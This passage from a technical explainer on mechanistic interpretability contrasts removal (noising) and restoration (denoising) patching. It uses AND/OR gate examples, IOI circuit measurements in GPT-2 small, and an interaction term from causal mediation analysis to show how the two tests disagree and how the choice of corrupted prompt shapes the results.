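A second invented circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary, but denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head's output is not enough because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace", whereas the neuron's own output already reflects what the head did.

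Restoration therefore favours late components, which can carry the finished result of many earlier steps. Their success doesn't make the earlier steps dispensable.

In a simple chain, unlike an AND gate, restoring either link is enough to recover the answer. Suppose A feeds B, B feeds the output, and nothing else that matters differs between the prompts. Restoring A lets B recompute its clean output, and restoring B supplies that output directly. Restoring one link is insufficient, as in an AND gate, only if a later step also needs other information that is still corrupted.

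### Four patterns and their exceptions

| Removal effect | Restoration effect | Usual reading | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Bottleneck | A very late component, or damage that looks like recovery |
| Large | Small | One necessary link among several | General damage, or a corrupted prompt that lacks something later steps need |
| Small | Large | Redundant route | A score with a threshold, or suppression that works on only one prompt |
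| Small | Small | Irrelevant component | A silent backup, or one link in one of two redundant chains |

If both effects are close to the full gap between the prompts' scores, a bottleneck is likely. Removal would have had little effect if a second route carried the same information, and restoration would have had little effect if the component needed another one that wasn't restored. But the whole vector at the last position, after the last layer, produces this pattern in every language model, because the model computes its next-token prediction from that vector alone. Effects of 50% in both directions may seem large, but they don't establish a bottleneck, since two components that each add half of the gap will both show them.

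The logit difference can show a false recovery. Suppose it is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, where the names are swapped. A restoration that only scrambles the output could bring it to 0, which closes half the gap without supplying the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

A large removal effect with little restoration is consistent with an AND gate, but general damage from noising can also cause the removal effect. The restoration test may also have been unable to succeed, as with some of the IOI heads below.

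A small removal effect with a large restoration effect suggests redundancy. The gaze heads, which read a letter from an image, are a confirmed example, since blocking them did little harm but copying their queries usually redirected the answer. The comparison can also help separate recruitment from relaxation. In both of the invented models used earlier to illustrate that distinction, removing head A lowers the logit by 0.6. If the corrupted prompt reduces both components' contributions to zero, restoring A raises the logit by 2.0 in the recruitment model. Under the same condition, restoring A in the relaxation model raises the logit by only 0.6, provided that the later component opposes A as strongly on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one.

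Measuring accuracy can produce the same pattern without any compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs cases in which restoring any single component flips the model's decision, but ablating any single component does not. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and two components each contribute +2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The total score is +4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Restoring one component raises the score from −2 to +1 and flips the answer, while corrupting one lowers it from +4 to +1 and leaves the answer unchanged. The components therefore look like an OR gate when only the answer is measured, even though each one changes the score by 3 points in both tests, regardless of the other component's state.

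When corrupting and restoring a component both have small effects, the evidence is weakest, because the component may still matter. It may do essential work that is the same on both prompts, or it may be an input to one of two redundant chains that each need two inputs. In the second case, corrupting the component leaves the other chain working, and restoring it alone leaves its chain's other input corrupted.

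Whether restoration can find a dormant backup depends on why the backup is dormant. In the small model that Gong and colleagues constructed, the backup is active but has no influence while the primary set is present. If a corrupted prompt made both inactive, restoring the backup's output would bring back the whole answer. But if a backup is inactive in the clean run, its output there contains nothing useful to copy. The IOI backup L10H2 is close to this case. Removing it matters far more once the name movers are gone, but restoring it raises the logit difference by only 0.126.

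### Using both directions to map a circuit

Chen and colleagues label the connections in a circuit by searching for important ones twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

Most circuit searches use only noising, which causes them to miss inputs to OR gates. Suppose a search tests connections one at a time. It corrupts the first input of an OR gate, and because this changes nothing, it leaves that input corrupted. Corrupting the second input then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps that input. The order of testing determines which of the two equivalent inputs appears in the finished circuit.

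Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. The OR result was nearly guaranteed because the noising search had already rejected those connections, so the comparisons between one and two removals are better evidence.

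OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that copy a name, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that redundant parts are interchangeable and that dependent parts supply different things.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits about equal in size, which reduces the problem but assumes that this is the right balance. Removing their combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuit covered more of what the model uses. But when run in isolation, it reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuit did.

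### What the difference between the effects measures

Gates are all-or-nothing, but real effects come in degrees. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact account of the difference between removal and restoration, using terms from causal mediation analysis, the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables. They call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of the four scores:

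$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{01}}_{\text{removal}} = \underbrace{Y_{10}-Y_{00}}_{\text{restoration}} + \underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{01}-Y_{10}+Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the run is clean instead of corrupted. For a clean score of 4 and a corrupted score of 0, the simple arrangements give:

| Arrangement | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Removal | Restoration | Interaction |
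|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AND gate | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| OR gate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Equal contributions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the two "parts" are the component and everything else that the corruption changes, this interaction equals $-I$. A negative value therefore points towards redundancy here, whereas a positive $I$ does so for a pair of ablations.

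The "rest of the run" means the information that flows past the component through the residual stream and the other components in its layer. Later layers receive both and combine them. If they responded linearly, the two contributions would simply add and the interaction would be zero. Otherwise,

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\| ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in the information that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how sharply the later layers' response $\Psi$ curves.

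Some test models barely show this effect. Researchers sometimes check interpretability methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose mechanisms they know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found that the interaction was essentially zero everywhere in 99 of them. A method that works on these compiled models may not have been tested on a case where removal and restoration disagree.

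### Nearly enough, yet hardly missed

They then measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The figures below are average changes in the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Restoration | Removal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
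| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |

For L9H9, the decomposition is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. Restoring this head alone recovers 2.575, about 70% of the 3.68 lost by ablating all 144 heads. L9H9 ranks first among the model's heads by restoration but twelfth by removal.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect removing a redundant head to still lower performance, because backup heads usually compensate for only part of the loss. L9H6 is an exception. Restoring it helps, but so does removing it, and it is 142nd out of 144 heads in the removal ranking.

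The duplicate-token and induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, show the opposite pattern. Removing L5H5 causes a loss of 1.082, the second largest for any head, but restoring it has almost no effect. A corrupted prompt with three different names contains no repetition for these heads to detect. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers would have no "Mary" to copy even if they received a perfect signal about which name to avoid. The near-zero restoration effect shows that L5H5 can't produce the answer without other clean information, but it doesn't measure how well L5H5 helps to detect the repeated name.

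The same prompt may inflate the restoration effect of L9H9. In the clean run, the copy-suppression head L10H7 can attend to "Mary" and counteract the name movers. In the corrupted run, L10H7 has no "Mary" to attend to, so the restored name should be suppressed less. Part of the −2.281 may therefore come from missing suppression rather than from other heads compensating. L10H7's effect depends on the name movers, since removing it after they have been removed lowers the logit difference by 0.27 instead of raising it.

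A head's interaction also doesn't identify its backup or the component it backs up. L10H10 has a clearly negative interaction of −0.368 although it doesn't compensate for the name movers, while L11H2 does compensate for them but has an interaction of only +0.002. Each value describes a head's relation to everything else in the run, so opposite relations can cancel. Finding a head's partner still requires removing the two together.

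The restoration effects behind these averages vary a lot between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation is larger than the average effect.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the verdict

Removal and restoration measure only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly decides which components seem important. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for IOI. If the clean prompt contains "Mary and John … John", the main ones are:

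| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by removal and by restoration under two kinds of corruption. When the corruption swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

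Other tasks follow the same trend. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. When prompts are similar, the component and its surroundings both change less between them, so the bound above on their interaction is lower.

High agreement between the two tests can therefore result from the prompts and doesn't show that the ranking is complete. With swapped names, the removal ranking puts all four induction heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26. Swapping the names throughout keeps the repeated name in the same position, so a head that encodes only that position would have nearly the same output on both prompts, and neither test could detect its importance.

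Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using small changes when searching for components. Small changes help isolate what each component tracks, and they make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then corrupts all components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives.

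Some studies corrupt the input by adding random noise instead of changing the words. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the noise level. If the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

### Restoring and zeroing the same components

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared restoration with ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of names. Each pair had two indirect object identification (IOI) prompts that swap the giver and recipient of an item. For each pair, Khemais used a search to choose up to six attention heads or MLPs whose outputs best restored the first prompt's answer when copied together from that prompt's run into the other's. Khemais then set the outputs of those components to zero. Setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to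 deleting the weights that produce it, so the result also applies to edits to the model's weights.

| Names | Share of the answer restored | Difference between restoration and ablation effects | Contrast between the prompts left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
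| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The two interventions disagreed on all five pairs. The Anna/Mike pair shows redundancy most clearly. Six components were enough to restore the answer completely, but zeroing them left 76% of the contrast between the two prompts, so other parts of the model must still have carried information that distinguished the prompts.

The Mary/John result needs a different interpretation. The effects differ by 0.678, but zeroing removed about three-quarters of the contrast, so these components were important. Restoration measures how much a component's contribution differs between the prompts, while zeroing also removes whatever the component contributes to both. For example, a component that adds 5 points on one prompt and 4 on the other has a restoration effect of 1, but zeroing it on the first prompt lowers the score by 5, even if all contributions are additive.

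The study changed both the direction of the test and the replacement value at once. It also reports the gap as an absolute difference, so readers can't tell which intervention had the larger effect. Noising the same six components with outputs from the paired prompt would isolate the effect of direction.
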